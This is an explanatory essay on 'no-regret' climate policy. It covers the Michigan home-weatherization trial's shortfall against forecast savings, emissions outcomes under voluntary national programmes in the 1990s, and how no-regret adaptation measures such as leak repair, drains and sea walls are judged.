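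The researchers then calculated the rate of return, meaning the interest rate at which the savings would exactly repay the investment. These are the results for a 16-year lifetime.

| Measure of return | With forecast savings | With measured savings |
|---|---|---|
| To a household that pays for the work itself | 11.9% a year | −2.3% a year |
| The same, plus the value of avoided emissions | 15.4% a year | 0.1% a year |
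| To society as a whole | 3.1% a year | −7.8% a year |
| Cost per ton of carbon dioxide avoided, at a 3% discount rate | $38 | $201 |

The return to society is the lowest because part of a household's saving is a cost shifted to other customers. In 2013 Michigan households paid about $10.46 per million BTU for gas that traded at about $3.73. Much of the difference covers pipes and other fixed costs. These costs stay the same when one household burns less gas, so other customers end up paying a larger share of them.

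The −7.8% return includes a credit of $38 for each ton of carbon dioxide avoided. The no-regret test excludes that credit, so by that test the programme did even worse. Even the forecast return to society, 3.1%, is below the 4% to 6% discount rate that the IPCC considered justified for mitigation projects in rich countries. The returns were low partly because American gas was unusually cheap, and the same work would earn a higher return in a country with expensive gas. But even if the whole retail price counted as a saving to society, the measured return would be only 0.1%.

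The trial's estimate of 20% is imprecise because so few extra homes were weatherized, and its 95% confidence range runs from roughly 4% to 36%. Savings at the top of that range would be about half the forecast and would nearly cover the cost, at least at retail prices. The researchers therefore also compared homes that the programme had weatherized with those of applicants still waiting or unsuccessful. This comparison drew on 7,304 applicants and gave a much more precise estimate, of 8% to 10%. It is less reliable in other ways because these households were not a random sample, and errors in the programme's records may have pushed the estimate down. Still, it makes the upper end of the trial's range less plausible.

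The low take-up of the free work is also relevant to the efficiency gap. Only about 15% of the encouraged households applied, and fewer than half of those had the work done, even though the offer removed several of the usual obstacles. Nobody had to borrow, no landlord was involved because the programme served homeowners during the trial, and canvassers explained it in person. But applicants had to produce utility bills, proof of earnings, social security cards and the deeds to the house, and could wait more than a year. Some people probably also doubted that the work would do much. The researchers spent over $1,000 on encouragement for each additional home weatherized, more than 20% of the cost of the measures. The returns in the table exclude this expense.

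### Why the forecasts were too high

Fowlie and colleagues checked several possible explanations for the shortfall. The winters were colder than average, which should have increased the savings. The programme did not overpay for the work, since three of four common measures cost less than in a similar Wisconsin scheme and the fourth cost about the same. They found no sign that less experienced contractors delivered a smaller share of the forecast savings, although their measure of experience was imperfect.

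The remaining possible explanation is the computer model, which, before any work began, overestimated the homes' gas consumption by more than 25%. This made the houses look leakier and the repairs more valuable than they were. It doesn't account for the whole error, and the researchers say they have no definitive explanation, but they point out that contractors face no penalty when savings fall short. According to a survey by the American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy, regulators in about four-fifths of American states with substantial efficiency programmes measure savings with engineering forecasts made in advance. Officials in those states could therefore report for years that a failing programme was meeting its goals.

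Energy savings have also fallen short of forecasts outside Michigan. In the Wisconsin scheme, which was open to households of any income, Allcott and Greenstone (2017) found that gas savings were 29% of the forecast, almost the same share as in Michigan, and that the returns to society were negative. Fowlie and colleagues also cite shortfalls from California's building codes and a Mexican scheme to replace old appliances. The Michigan results may still be unusual, because they come from poorer households during an economic slump, when stimulus money had raised the programme's national budget from $450 million a year to almost $5 billion and local agencies were struggling to spend it. But Michigan's cold winters and old homes should have left plenty of waste to remove.

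### The rebound effect

A more efficient heating system makes warmth cheaper, so people may turn up the thermostat and use up some of the energy saved. Economists call this the rebound effect. The IPCC noted in 2001 that the same can happen with cars. If a more efficient engine lowers the cost of each kilometre, drivers may take more trips.

Rebound reduces the emissions cut from an efficiency measure, but it doesn't make the measure a worse deal for the people who use it. A family that chooses a warmer house over a smaller bill presumably values the warmth more. A large rebound would therefore have supported the claim that efficiency pays, while weakening the claim that it helps the climate.

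Older estimates of rebound often relied on engineers' forecasts of energy savings. Dubin, Miedema and Chandran (1986), for example, ran an experiment on fewer than 400 households and assumed these forecasts were correct when estimating how much extra heating people had chosen. If the forecasts are too high, this method counts part of the error as rebound.

Fowlie and colleagues measured indoor temperatures directly. On cold days in March and April 2013, surveyors tried to contact 6,400 households from the group of applicants. They read the thermostat in 899 homes and took the indoor temperature in 688. The weatherized homes were about 0.65 degrees Fahrenheit warmer, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance and disappeared when the researchers dropped the most extreme readings. Thermostats in the weatherized homes were set about 0.6 degrees lower, perhaps because a house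 without draughts feels comfortable at a lower temperature.

Even if the extra 0.65 degrees was real, it would explain very little of the $420 annual gap between forecast and measured savings. Heating a weatherized home by one more degree cost about $1.67 a month, so the extra warmth would have cost around $6.50 over a six-month winter. To account for the whole gap, the families would have had to keep their homes about 40 degrees warmer than before.

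Only about one in ten of the targeted households let a surveyor measure their indoor temperature, and these were not a random sample. The survey also covered only indoor temperature, so it could not detect indirect effects. A family that saves $233 on its bills may spend it on a flight, and lower demand for gas may reduce the price and lead others to burn more. The Michigan result is therefore good evidence against a large direct rebound in home heating, but it provides little evidence about rebound across the economy.

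### Where efficiency has paid

Other evidence suggests that efficiency measures do pay for themselves, though most of it is less rigorous. The IPCC reported in 1995 that many evaluations of efficiency programmes had found benefits larger than costs. These programmes included product standards, voluntary agreements, incentives and government purchasing schemes. In 2001 the panel added that some programmes to reduce electricity demand had produced significant gains. Marit Assenza's *Energy efficiency means no regrets* describes a Norwegian scheme of the early 1990s that paid bakeries to heat the rest of the building with waste heat from the ovens, an idea borrowed from metal-processing plants. Assenza reports that the energy savings were significant.

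Fowlie and colleagues are sceptical of much of this literature. They describe hundreds of evaluations, many of which lack a proper control group or rely on simulations. Many were also paid for by utilities that could face sanctions if their programmes fell short. These are good reasons to discount favourable results, but not to assume that the measures fail to pay for themselves. The Michigan figures don't show that every measure fails either. The trial tested whole packages of work, typically attic insulation and draught-proofing, often with wall insulation or a new furnace, and a cheap item could pay for itself inside a package that loses money. Industrial heat recovery is also a different kind of investment, because a bakery has a few large ovens and an owner who watches the fuel bill, whereas an auditor in an old house has to guess what is inside the walls.

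The strongest evidence against the engineers' view therefore concerns home retrofits. This weakens the no-regret case because the IPCC expected buildings to offer the most savings at no net cost.

### When health benefits decide the answer

A worked example with the Michigan figures shows how much depends on what the analyst counts. The job costs $4,585 and lasts 16 years. At a discount rate of 6%, a saving of one dollar a year over that period is worth

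(1 − 1.06⁻¹⁶) ÷ 0.06 ≈ $10.11 today.

| Benefits counted | Per year | Worth today | Minus the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast savings on bills | $653 | $6,600 | +$2,010 |
| Measured savings on bills | $233 | $2,350 | −$2,230 |
| Measured savings at wholesale energy prices | about $80 | $810 | −$3,780 |
| The same, plus the government's estimate of health benefits | | $5,810 | +$1,220 |

A sensible homeowner would go ahead based on the forecast, but would lose nearly half the money at the measured savings. The wholesale row comes closer to the IPCC's test because it excludes savings that only shift costs onto other households. Its figure of $80 a year is approximate, worked back from the returns that Fowlie and colleagues published.

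Cleaner outdoor air makes almost no difference here because natural gas produces little local pollution. At the damage values the researchers used, the cleaner air from burning less gas at home was worth under a dollar a year. The benefit can be larger elsewhere. The IPCC concluded in 2007 that the health gains from cleaner air could offset a substantial fraction of mitigation costs, and a household that replaced a coal stove would have a much stronger case. Counting avoided carbon emissions would add about $55 a year, or some $550 over the life of the work, but the no-regret rule excludes that benefit, and it would not close the gap even if included.

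Health benefits inside the home could close the gap. An evaluation for the US Department of Energy, which runs the programme, put the value of preventing deaths at nearly $5,000 for a typical retrofit. With that added to the wholesale savings, the retrofit's benefits exceed its cost, and they still would if the health figure were about a quarter lower.

Fowlie and colleagues rejected the estimate. The evaluators had asked households whether anyone had needed medical attention in the past year because the home was too cold or too hot, then used a chain of assumptions to turn the answers into death rates. They did not test whether the result was statistically significant. They also left out the harm from radon and formaldehyde, two indoor pollutants that increased in weatherized homes. And if the homes were barely warmer after the work, it is hard to see how warmth could have saved many lives.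 These objections are serious, but the Michigan researchers did not measure health either, so a smaller benefit is still possible.

This is a political problem for a policy that appealed because it was uncontroversial. Anyone can check a saving on a fuel bill, whatever they think about the climate. If the case for a retrofit rests instead on a disputed estimate of lives saved, a climate sceptic who accepted it for cheaper heating has to be persuaded again.

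## What did emissions do where "no regrets" was the rule?

The Michigan trial shows whether one kind of measure saved money, but governments had promised something larger. Industrialized countries that relied on no-regret measures can all be judged against the non-binding aim in the 1992 climate convention (UNFCCC), which was to return emissions to 1990 levels by 2000.

Many governments expected almost from the start to miss the target. Hecht and Tirpak noted in 1995 that Japan was projecting a 3.1% rise in carbon dioxide emissions and that Canada would overshoot its target. The UNFCCC secretariat's review of the first 15 national reports, *Compilation and synthesis of national communications from Annex I Parties* (1994), found that nine of the 15 governments projected an increase even with their climate policies in place.

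The table compares those projections with the results in the UNFCCC's *Compilation and synthesis report on third national communications* (2003). The projections cover only carbon dioxide, while the results cover all the main greenhouse gases, so small differences between them mean little. Both leave out forests and land clearing. The last column adjusts the results for population growth.

| Country | Carbon dioxide in 1990 (million tonnes) | Projected change in carbon dioxide, 1990–2000 | Actual change in all gases, 1990–2000 | Actual change per head |
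|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 289 | +16% | +18% | +5% |
| Canada | 457 | +11% | +20% | +8% |
| United States | 4,957 | +3% | +14% | +3% |
| Norway | 36 | +12% | +6% | 0% |
| Japan | 1,173 | +2% | +11% | +8% |
| Britain | 584 | 0% | −13% | −16% |
| Germany | 1,012 | none for 2000 | −19% | −22% |

Population growth accounts for about two-thirds of the increase in Australia and the United States. This is only a partial excuse, because the aim applied to total emissions and governments knew roughly how fast their populations were growing.

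### Australia's conditional target

In 1990 the Australian government under Bob Hawke adopted one of the strictest targets of any country, to hold emissions at their 1988 level by 2000 and cut them by 20% by 2005. But its measures must not have "net adverse economic impacts nationally or on Australia's trade competitiveness" unless other major emitters took similar action. In *Australia*, a history of the country's climate law, Mascher and Hodgkinson (2013) argue that this condition made the target a no-regrets strategy from the beginning.

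Hawke's successor, Paul Keating, published a national strategy in 1992. Most of its measures were voluntary, and officials designed them to cause minimal disturbance to the whole community or to any single industry or region. That is a much stricter test than the IPCC's, which depends only on the net result for society. Closing an old coal plant might pass the IPCC's test and still fail the Australian one, because one region would bear most of the losses.

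Bulkeley (2001), in *No regrets*, describes how Australian policymakers partly reconciled economic and environmental aims by progressively narrowing the scales on which they weighed costs and benefits, and by leaving out the environment's non-material benefits. The protection of single industries and regions in the 1992 strategy fits this description, as would a calculation that counts a farmer's income from clearing land but assigns no value to the forest. Bulkeley concluded that the conflict between climate policy and business as usual remained and continued to limit effective emission cuts.

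John Howard, prime minister from 1996 to 2007, kept the no-regrets policy. His government went somewhat beyond voluntary measures by setting a mandatory target for renewable energy and creating the Australian Greenhouse Office, the first government agency in the world to deal only with greenhouse gases. But emissions from energy kept rising.

A fall in land clearing hid much of the increase in Australia's emissions. In the Kyoto negotiations of 1997, Australia won a limit 8% above its 1990 emissions and the right to include land clearing in the calculation. Australians had cleared an unusually large area in 1990, 675,000 hectares, and state governments had since restricted clearing. According to *The Political Economy of Climate Change* (Hamilton 2006), a lecture by a prominent critic of the Howard government, Australia's emissions rose by 2.3% between 1990 and 2004 with land clearing included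 and by 25.1% without it. Emissions from energy use rose by 34.7%. The government could therefore truthfully say that it was on course to meet its Kyoto limit, although the fall in land clearing had little to do with climate policy.

Howard still refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol because, he said, it would hurt the economy. According to Hamilton, modelling the government had commissioned put the extra cost of ratifying at 0.21% of national income in 2020. On those figures, Australians would have become twice as rich as they were in 2000 about eight weeks later than if Australia had stayed out. In the same modelling, ratifying cost slightly less than staying out in 2010, because other countries' cuts would reduce demand for Australian coal either way. But a government that holds strictly to no regrets has to refuse even a small cost.

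State governments lost patience first, and New South Wales introduced a mandatory emissions trading scheme in 2003. Other states joined it in planning a national one. A severe drought increased public concern. In July 2007 Howard promised a national trading scheme by 2011, but lost the election that November to Kevin Rudd, who had called climate change the great moral challenge of his generation.

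Rudd ratified the Kyoto Protocol and in May 2009 introduced a bill that would have required about 1,000 companies, responsible for 75% of the country's emissions, to hold a permit for every tonne they emitted. The Senate rejected it. Julia Gillard's government passed the Clean Energy Act in November 2011, and companies began paying a carbon price in July 2012. Mascher and Hodgkinson called the law a momentous step but warned that the tension with the country's economic interests remained. Tony Abbott's government repealed the carbon price in July 2014 and went back to paying companies that volunteered to cut emissions. Australia had a national carbon price for two of the 25 years after Hawke announced his target.

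### Voluntary programmes in the United States

In April 1993 Bill Clinton accepted the target that George H. W. Bush had refused, committing the United States to returning its emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. In October he published the Climate Change Action Plan. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed part of the plan in *Global Warming* (1997). According to GAO, the plan aimed to cut emissions in 2000 from a projected 1,568 million tonnes of carbon equivalent to 1,459 million, slightly below the 1990 level. That was a saving of 109 million tonnes, or about 7%.

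The target was new, but most of the methods already existed. Two of the plan's best-known schemes, Green Lights (1991) and Energy Star (1992), had started under Bush. The plan was in substance a no-regrets policy, since it relied primarily on voluntary action and the EPA's 20 programmes offered information and tools to help organizations reduce emissions wherever it made economic sense.

GAO examined four programmes, which together received about a third of the EPA's funding under the plan. The savings in the table are in millions of tonnes of carbon equivalent a year.

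| Programme | Savings reported by 1996 | Savings projected for 2000 | Allowance for what would have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green Lights (efficient lighting) | 0.6 | 3.9 | None |
| Waste reduction and recycling | 0.9–2.4 | 4.1–8.9 | Companies reported their general recycling separately |
| Coalbed methane | 1.1 | 2.6 | EPA removed 60% of the total |
| State and local outreach | 0.8 | 1.7 | EPA halved the main estimate, without analysis |

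Green Lights was the most expensive of the four, with a budget of $20.1 million in 1996. Its 2,308 members promised to survey all their buildings and, within five years, to upgrade the lighting in 90% of the space where this was profitable. Members who had been in the programme for five years had upgraded 34%. EPA officials expected the rate to improve because they were now giving members more help. The members who joined in 1995 had exceeded their second-year goal.

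Not all the savings that members achieved were due to the programme. About a quarter of members made, sold or installed lighting products, and would presumably have fitted efficient lights in their own buildings anyway. Electricity companies had also paid members $143 million in rebates. All seven organizations that GAO interviewed after they completed the programme praised it, but five said they would have done some or all of the work without it. The EPA replied that Green Lights had also influenced companies that never joined, and that those companies' uncounted savings probably made up for the overcounting. GAO pointed out that the agency had measured neither amount.

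The evidence for the outreach programme was weaker still. Most of its reported savings came from a project in which hardware shops displayed material about energy-saving products. On paper, the project saved more carbon than Green Lights. The EPA estimated that 8 million households had cut their energy use by 10% because of it, then halved the figure to 5% to be cautious. GAO could find no analysis behind either number. The hardware trade association had surveyed participating shops and a control group and found no overall difference in sales, although too few shops replied for a firm conclusion.

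The EPA made a more careful estimate for the coalbed methane programme, which encouraged mining companies to capture and sell methane instead of releasing it. A 1992 law had already made capture easier by dealing with disputes over who owned the gas, so the EPA estimated how much methane companies would have captured because of the law alone and claimed credit only for the remaining 40%.

By 2000 American emissions were 14% above the 1990 level. The 1993 plan had projected a rise of only about 7% if the government did nothing. Part of the reason for the difference is that the economy grew faster and oil was cheaper than the plan assumed. White House officials had cited that risk in 1992 when they refused a binding target.

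The federal government nevertheless continued to use voluntary schemes. George W. Bush's administration added two more, Climate Leaders and Climate VISION. GAO's *Climate Change* (2006) reported that some participants had not completed programme steps as soon as expected.

### What became of Energy Star

Energy Star has lasted much longer than Green Lights. It is a voluntary label for products and buildings that use less energy than standard ones and perform at least as well. If a certified product costs more, lower bills should make up the difference within a reasonable time, so the purchase is meant to be no-regret for the buyer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *ENERGY STAR Program* (2026), the label began with computers and monitors and now covers more than 70 product categories, as well as homes, offices and factories.

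The EPA estimates that in 2020 participants saved 520 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity and $42 billion on their bills, and avoided 400 million tonnes of greenhouse gases. That would be around 7% of the country's emissions, far more than anyone claimed for Green Lights. But the estimate has the same problem, because some buyers would have chosen an efficient refrigerator without the label. Certification is now more reliable. After a covert GAO test in 2010 showed that it was vulnerable to fraud, the programme began to require certification by independent bodies, which retest a share of the models every year. Those tests can confirm that a refrigerator is efficient, but not whether the label led someone to buy it.

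In 2025 the Trump administration proposed to end Energy Star's funding, and the EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, said that the programme should be privatized. Spending bills from committees in both chambers of Congress kept the money, according to Building Design + Construction's *Strong bipartisan support in Congress for saving the Energy Star program* (2025). Michigan Public (2026) reported that the final budget package passed the House by 397 votes to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15. The votes were on the whole package, which set aside at least $33 million for Energy Star. Between 2007 and 2011, the EPA alone had received about $50 million a year for the programme.

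In March 2026 the two agencies agreed to make the Department of Energy the lead agency (DOE and EPA 2026), and they expect to complete the transfer by July 2027. The Congressional Research Service notes that the EPA has not worked on updating the label's requirements since early 2025. Broad support in Congress has so far protected the budget better than it has protected this work. The label saves energy only if its requirements are stricter than what ordinary products already meet. Officials normally review them once certified products reach about half of sales, or about 35% for long-lived appliances. If nobody raises the requirements, more ordinary products will qualify and the label will become less informative to buyers.

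### Canada and Norway

Canada's emissions rose by 20%, the largest increase in the table. Its 1994 projection, which already allowed for federal and provincial policies, was 11%. Canadian governments relied mainly on voluntary action by industry in the 1990s. Canada and Australia both exported large amounts of energy, and they and the United States had some of the lowest fuel taxes in the industrialized world. Low fuel prices weaken a no-regrets policy, as cheap gas did in Michigan. The IPCC's *Implications for global climate change policy*, part of the 2007 assessment, lists the decision to exploit Canada's tar sands among choices made for other reasons that overwhelmed efforts to reduce emissions.

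Norway is a mixed case. It paid companies to invest in efficiency, as in the bakery scheme. But it also introduced carbon taxes in 1991, which go beyond no regrets if the reason for them is the climate. Its emissions rose by 6%, about half the increase it had projected for carbon dioxide, but did not rise per head.

That looks like a modest success for the combination, but much of it came from cuts in gases other than carbon dioxide. Norway's emissions of fluorinated gases, which come from industry, fell from 5.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 1990 to 2.0 million in 2000. If those emissions had stayed at their 1990 level, Norway's total would have risen by roughly 12%, close to the projection for carbon dioxide. Neither the bakery scheme nor the carbon taxes covered those gases. Norway also had fewer cheap ways to cut emissions than most countries, because it already relied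 heavily on hydropower and had few good sites left for new dams.

### What emissions would have been without the programmes

Rising emissions don't prove that the programmes failed, because emissions might have risen more without them. That alternative can only be estimated, and governments told the UNFCCC in 2003 that they had trouble constructing a baseline and separating the effects of one measure from another.

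Without the EPA's programmes, American emissions in 2000 might have been roughly 15% to 17% above the 1990 level instead of 14%. The four programmes that GAO examined had reported savings of about 3 to 5 million tonnes of carbon by 1996. They received a third of the EPA's money under the plan, so if the others did equally well per dollar, the EPA's programmes together saved 10 to 15 million tonnes, or up to 1% of national emissions. The EPA expected the four to save 12 to 17 million tonnes in 2000, which on the same assumption gives a total of 2% to 3% of national emissions. This estimate leaves out other departments' programmes, but it also relies on the EPA's own figures, which GAO had given good reasons to doubt.

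Hamilton's lecture summarizes an OECD review of voluntary programmes, which attributed only about a quarter of the improvement to the programmes themselves. Companies usually met the targets they set themselves, he reports, but those targets often included improvements they had already made or planned for commercial reasons. The programmes were mostly effective where governments credibly threatened regulation, which Howard's government never did. Hamilton therefore argues that Australia's main scheme for business, the Greenhouse Challenge, achieved virtually nothing. He was campaigning against the policy and describing the OECD's work second-hand, but GAO's interviews with American companies are consistent with his account.

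Other government policies worked against the programmes. Several countries opened their electricity markets to competition in the 1990s, which lowered prices and weakened the incentive to save energy. Economists would normally count this as a no-regret reform too, but it could raise emissions. In 2003 the UNFCCC found that in many countries the climate policies of the early 1990s were "apparently not sufficient" or had taken much longer than expected to put into effect. It saw some slowing of emissions growth by the end of the decade, which it attributed partly to climate policy and partly to slower economic growth and milder winters.

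### Countries that cut their emissions

The industrialized countries as a group met the aim for 2000, with combined emissions 3% below the 1990 level, almost entirely because communist economies collapsed. Estonia's output fell by 32% between 1990 and 1994, and its emissions in 2000 were 55% lower than in 1990. Emissions in the former communist countries fell by 37%, while those of the richer countries rose by 8%. The United States and Australia, the two that had rejected the Kyoto Protocol, accounted for two-thirds of that increase. By 2004, the richer countries' emissions were 11% above the 1990 level, according to IEMA's *Greenhouse gas emissions worrying from industrialised nations says UN* (2006).

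Germany and Britain made the largest cuts among the big Western economies, and both had help from events unrelated to the climate. Germany's 1990 figure includes the East, so the collapse of East German industry lowered its total. In 1994 the German government projected that carbon dioxide emissions would fall 5% by 2005. Emissions of all greenhouse gases fell 19% by 2000, far more than it had expected from its policies.

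In Britain, electricity companies replaced coal with natural gas, which emits much less carbon dioxide for the same amount of electricity. The IPCC lists this switch among the most significant emission cuts anywhere, and as an example of a cut that came from policy made for other purposes, but it doesn't say how much of the British reduction the switch accounts for. In 1994, the government forecast that carbon dioxide emissions would grow by about 6% by 2000 without its climate measures, and that the measures would cancel that growth. Emissions of all gases in fact fell by 13%, which is 19 percentage points below the forecast without measures. Even if every measure worked as planned, climate policy would explain about a third of the difference. The comparison mixes carbon dioxide with other gases, so the true share could be somewhat higher or lower.

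In purely economic terms, Britain's switch to gas looks like a large no-regret measure, since it brought cheaper electricity and cleaner air as well as lower emissions. But much of the cost fell on coal miners and their towns, so the switch would not have qualified under Australia's 1992 rule, which tried to spare every industry and region.

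## What counts as a no-regret adaptation measure?

Governments applied the no-regret idea to adaptation later than to emissions, partly because for years they hardly discussed adaptation. Some people in the climate debate thought adaptation inferior to mitigation because it deals with the consequences of warming, not its cause. Others feared that discussing it would hinder mitigation. *Designing Climate Change Adaptation Policies* (Hallegatte, Lecocq and de Perthuis, 2011) dates the growth of interest in adaptation to the mid-2000s, when local authorities and businesses began asking how a warmer climate would affect them.

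### Why local forecasts were not enough

Climate models can disagree about whether a place will get wetter or drier, which makes it hard for a water engineer to design for the climate of 2090. *Investment Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty* (Hallegatte, Shah and colleagues, 2012), a World Bank paper, gives the example of Ghana, where one leading model projects 20% more rain by the end of the century than at the end of the last one, and another projects 30% less. Finer local modelling wouldn't help, because it would only add detail to two opposite projections. Averaging the models can be worse. Half of them project more rain over India and half project less, so the average shows no change, which neither half predicts.

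Even when the models agree, they may all be wrong in the same way. All the estimates of sea-level rise in the IPCC's 2007 assessment misrepresented how ice sheets behave, so the spread between them understated the uncertainty. Yet planners cannot wait for better models, because dams last 30 to 200 years, buildings last 30 to 150, and the layout of a city can outlast both.

A no-regret measure such as leak repair avoids the problem because the engineer doesn't have to know which model is right. The advantage is greatest for long-lived projects. *Accounting for the effects of climate change* (2025), guidance from Defra, the British environment department, describes changes in the UK's climate up to 2040 as reasonably predictable. After that the scenarios diverge, so officials must test anything that will last beyond 2040 against both 2°C and 4°C of warming.

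### The adaptation deficit

The idea also fitted because many places are badly protected against the weather they already have. UKCIP calls this shortfall an existing adaptation deficit, and treats recent storms, floods and droughts as evidence of it. If a town loses more to floods than good defences would cost, it should build them even if the climate never changes again. If warming then brings more floods, the defences are worth more. In 1996 the Canadian scientist Ian Burton listed six reasons for early adaptation, which Willows and colleagues reproduce. Two of them are that people benefit immediately from better protection against today's extremes and from scrapping policies that make them more vulnerable.

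The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami is a good example because it had nothing to do with the climate. A warning system would probably have saved many lives, according to Hallegatte, Lecocq and de Perthuis, but governments set one up only after the disaster.

If the protection pays for itself, why does nobody already have it? Economists asked the same question about insulation. *Ecosystem based Adaptation* (2014), a paper from the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), lists shortages of money and technology, poor information, the cost to households of arranging the protection, and legal and institutional obstacles. Politicians also find it easier to act after a disaster than before one. These are plausible reasons for a real deficit to persist, but the cost of overcoming them, which Willows and colleagues tell planners to include, can cancel the gain, as it can with insulation.

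Heavy weather losses also don't prove a deficit, since some protection costs more than the damage it prevents. In an example from Hallegatte and colleagues, protecting New Orleans against the strongest hurricanes would cost about $20 billion. Assuming such a storm strikes about once in 500 years and climate change makes no difference, they value the avoided losses at $1.3 billion with a 7% discount rate and $6 billion with a 3% rate. Both values are below the cost of protection, so on these figures the city has no deficit.

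They then adjust the figures. The full cost of a flood is at least twice what insurers count. Side effects on jobs, investment and settlement could double the benefits or halve them. Giving extra weight to losses because they fall on a minority of people, many of them poor, could add another 50%. With an unchanged climate, the adjusted benefits range from under $1 billion to about $36 billion. The same defences could therefore be either a waste of money or a no-regret measure, depending on the adjustments. People who agree to set climate change aside still have to agree on a discount rate and on how much weight to give to losses among the poor.

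### What the guidance says

In 2003 Willows and colleagues told British planners to look for no-regret options whenever they assessed a climate risk. They said such options help avoid two errors. Over-adaptation means spending on protection against a change that doesn't come, or that matters less than other risks. Under-adaptation means giving the climate too little weight and suffering for it. But they warned that in many cases there would be no such option.

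CCCEP's *Adaptation in the UK*, a later study by a British research centre for climate economics, seems to conclude the opposite. After case studies of flooding, water, food and biodiversity, it found that planners often had a range of no-regret options, and that there were only a few cases where climate uncertainty would force them into a choice they might badly regret. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the two meanings the 2003 guide gives the label, since few options are the best choice in every future but many more are worth having.

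The economist Stéphane Hallegatte presented no-regret measures as only one of five ways to cope with uncertainty in *Strategies to adapt to an uncertain climate change* (2008). The examples come from his later work with colleagues:

- no-regret measures, such as controlling leaks;
- reversible and flexible measures, such as insurance, which a company can adjust every year;
- safety margins in new construction, such as oversized drains;
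- "soft" measures that change institutions, finance or planning and involve little concrete;
- shorter time horizons, as when foresters plant species they can harvest sooner.

A measure can be both no-regret and reversible. Hallegatte and colleagues count limits on building in flood-prone parts of Louisiana and Florida as no-regret, because they would reduce losses today. Restrictive planning is also their main example of a reversible measure. A government that refuses to let people build on a river plain can change its mind almost immediately, but one that allows building cannot easily undo it. They acknowledge that refusing has a cost, because profitable buildings don't go up. Where land is valuable and floods are rare, that cost could exceed today's flood losses. The restriction would then no longer be no-regret, and it might still be wise only because it leaves the government free to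 allow building later.

The World Bank, as IUCN quotes it, applies the usual test that a measure must be justified in every plausible future. The working definition that IUCN shares with two United Nations agencies is looser. It also admits community measures that "do not worsen vulnerabilities to climate change", so painting a school would qualify. This is convenient for a project that has to satisfy many communities, but a finance ministry can't use the definition to judge whether money is well spent.

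The IPCC's 2022 assessment is more cautious about the label. Its chapter *Decision-Making Options for Managing Risk* (New, Reckien and colleagues) recommends, with medium confidence, identifying no-regret options as a useful starting point under deep uncertainty. It places successful adaptation and maladaptation at opposite ends of a continuum and finds that every kind of adaptation option could end up some way towards maladaptation. Whether a measure is no-regret therefore depends on where planners put it, who pays and who benefits, so they have to check each time.

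Governments have nevertheless found the category useful for drawing up budgets. *Ensuring sufficient means to adapt to climate change consequences in France* (2022), by the Paris climate-economics institute I4CE, proposes public spending of €2.3 billion a year on actions that are ready to start and, in the institute's words, often "no-regret". The word "often" suggests that the case for some of these actions depends on the forecast.

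### The usual measures and what they depend on

Early-warning systems come closest to being no-regret almost everywhere. Storms, floods and heat waves already kill people, a warning costs little compared with a wall, and forecasters can update the system as the climate changes. The benefit depends on whether people receive the warning and can act on it. New and colleagues report that climate information services often fail to reach the most vulnerable and isolated people. A system that sends text messages to people without phones, or tells people to leave when they have nowhere to go, costs money and brings few benefits under any climate.

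Leak repair pays because the utility has already collected, treated and pumped the water it is losing. Hallegatte and colleagues say that it almost always passes a cost-benefit test. But a utility normally fixes the cheapest leaks first, so this is more likely to hold for early repairs than for late ones. Suppose that a unit of new water costs 50, the first repairs save water at 20 a unit, and the last would save it at 70. The first repairs are no-regret, but the last would lose money unless droughts pushed the cost of new water above 70. Where water is plentiful and cheap, fewer repairs are no-regret. UKCIP also advises organizations to combine adaptation with planned maintenance, which for a utility would mean digging up the road once for both jobs.

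The case for bigger drains is strongest before they are built, because adding capacity at the design stage is cheap and replacing a finished system is expensive. In Copenhagen, engineers design drains for 70% more run-off than today's level. Part of that margin is for population growth, which the city expects anyway, and the rest is for heavier rain. Nobody could calculate the right figure from the climate models, so the engineers chose one large enough for almost any change the models project this century. UKCIP's examples include a smaller margin, the 20% that the Highways Agency in England adds to the rainfall in its calculations. In a city whose existing drains cope well, replacing them because of a forecast would not be no-regret or even low-regret. If the streets already flood every few years, the city has an adaptation deficit, and the same work may be worth its cost under today's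 rain.

Health services treat people who are ill now, however the climate changes, and a population with good care copes better with heat waves and epidemics. New and colleagues count universal access to health care among the adaptations with the most potential to change how societies cope, though with medium confidence. Health services need staff to protect anyone and are expensive to run, so they stay no-regret only while the health benefits justify the annual cost. Hospitals can also be built in the wrong place. Defra uses a hospital programme as an example of a policy that needs a climate risk assessment, because both the buildings and the staff may be vulnerable to the climate.

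The health example also raises the baseline problem, since a government that ought to provide health care anyway can hardly claim all the benefits for its climate policy. IUCN's project in the Panchase area of Nepal required its no-regret options to meet four principles. One was "additionality", which usually means that the money pays for something that would not otherwise have happened. A measure worth doing even without climate change can meet this requirement only if some barrier, such as a lack of credit, would have stopped people from doing it.

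Restored wetlands store water and slow floods, and they support wildlife and grazing even in years without flood or drought. In the Nor Yauyos Cochas reserve in the Peruvian Andes, two communities chose to manage high wetlands and grasslands, with some fencing and repairs to water channels, to store water, refill the groundwater and feed their animals through the dry season. The benefits last only if somebody maintains the works. IUCN warns that communities find expensive measures extremely hard to keep up alone, and advises projects to secure future funding from local government.

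Climate change can also damage wetlands themselves, unlike pipes and drains. A marsh that is worth its cost under today's rainfall may dry out in a much drier climate. Hallegatte, Lecocq and de Perthuis make a similar point about coral reefs, noting that plans for protecting small islands depend on reefs surviving warmer and more acidic seas, which is highly uncertain. A measure can therefore be worthwhile without climate change but not in every scenario.

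### Paying to keep a choice open

Sea walls can also be no-regret measures. Hallegatte and colleagues argue that today's storm surges already justify building them in many coastal cities. The right height still depends on how much the sea will rise.

Suppose the town can build a basic wall for 60, a basic wall on stronger foundations for 70, or a high wall for 100. The chance that the sea rises enough to matter is one half. If it does, the town must replace the basic wall for 90, but can raise the strengthened one for 35. The high wall needs no further work. All three protect the town equally well if the town does any later work in time, so only the costs differ. The table gives the total cost of each option, with the regret in brackets.

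| Choice now | Sea does not rise | Sea rises | Expected cost | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic wall | 60 (0) | 150 (50) | 105 | 50 |
| High wall | 100 (40) | 100 (0) | 100 | 40 |
| Basic wall on stronger foundations | 70 (10) | 105 (5) | 87.5 | 10 |

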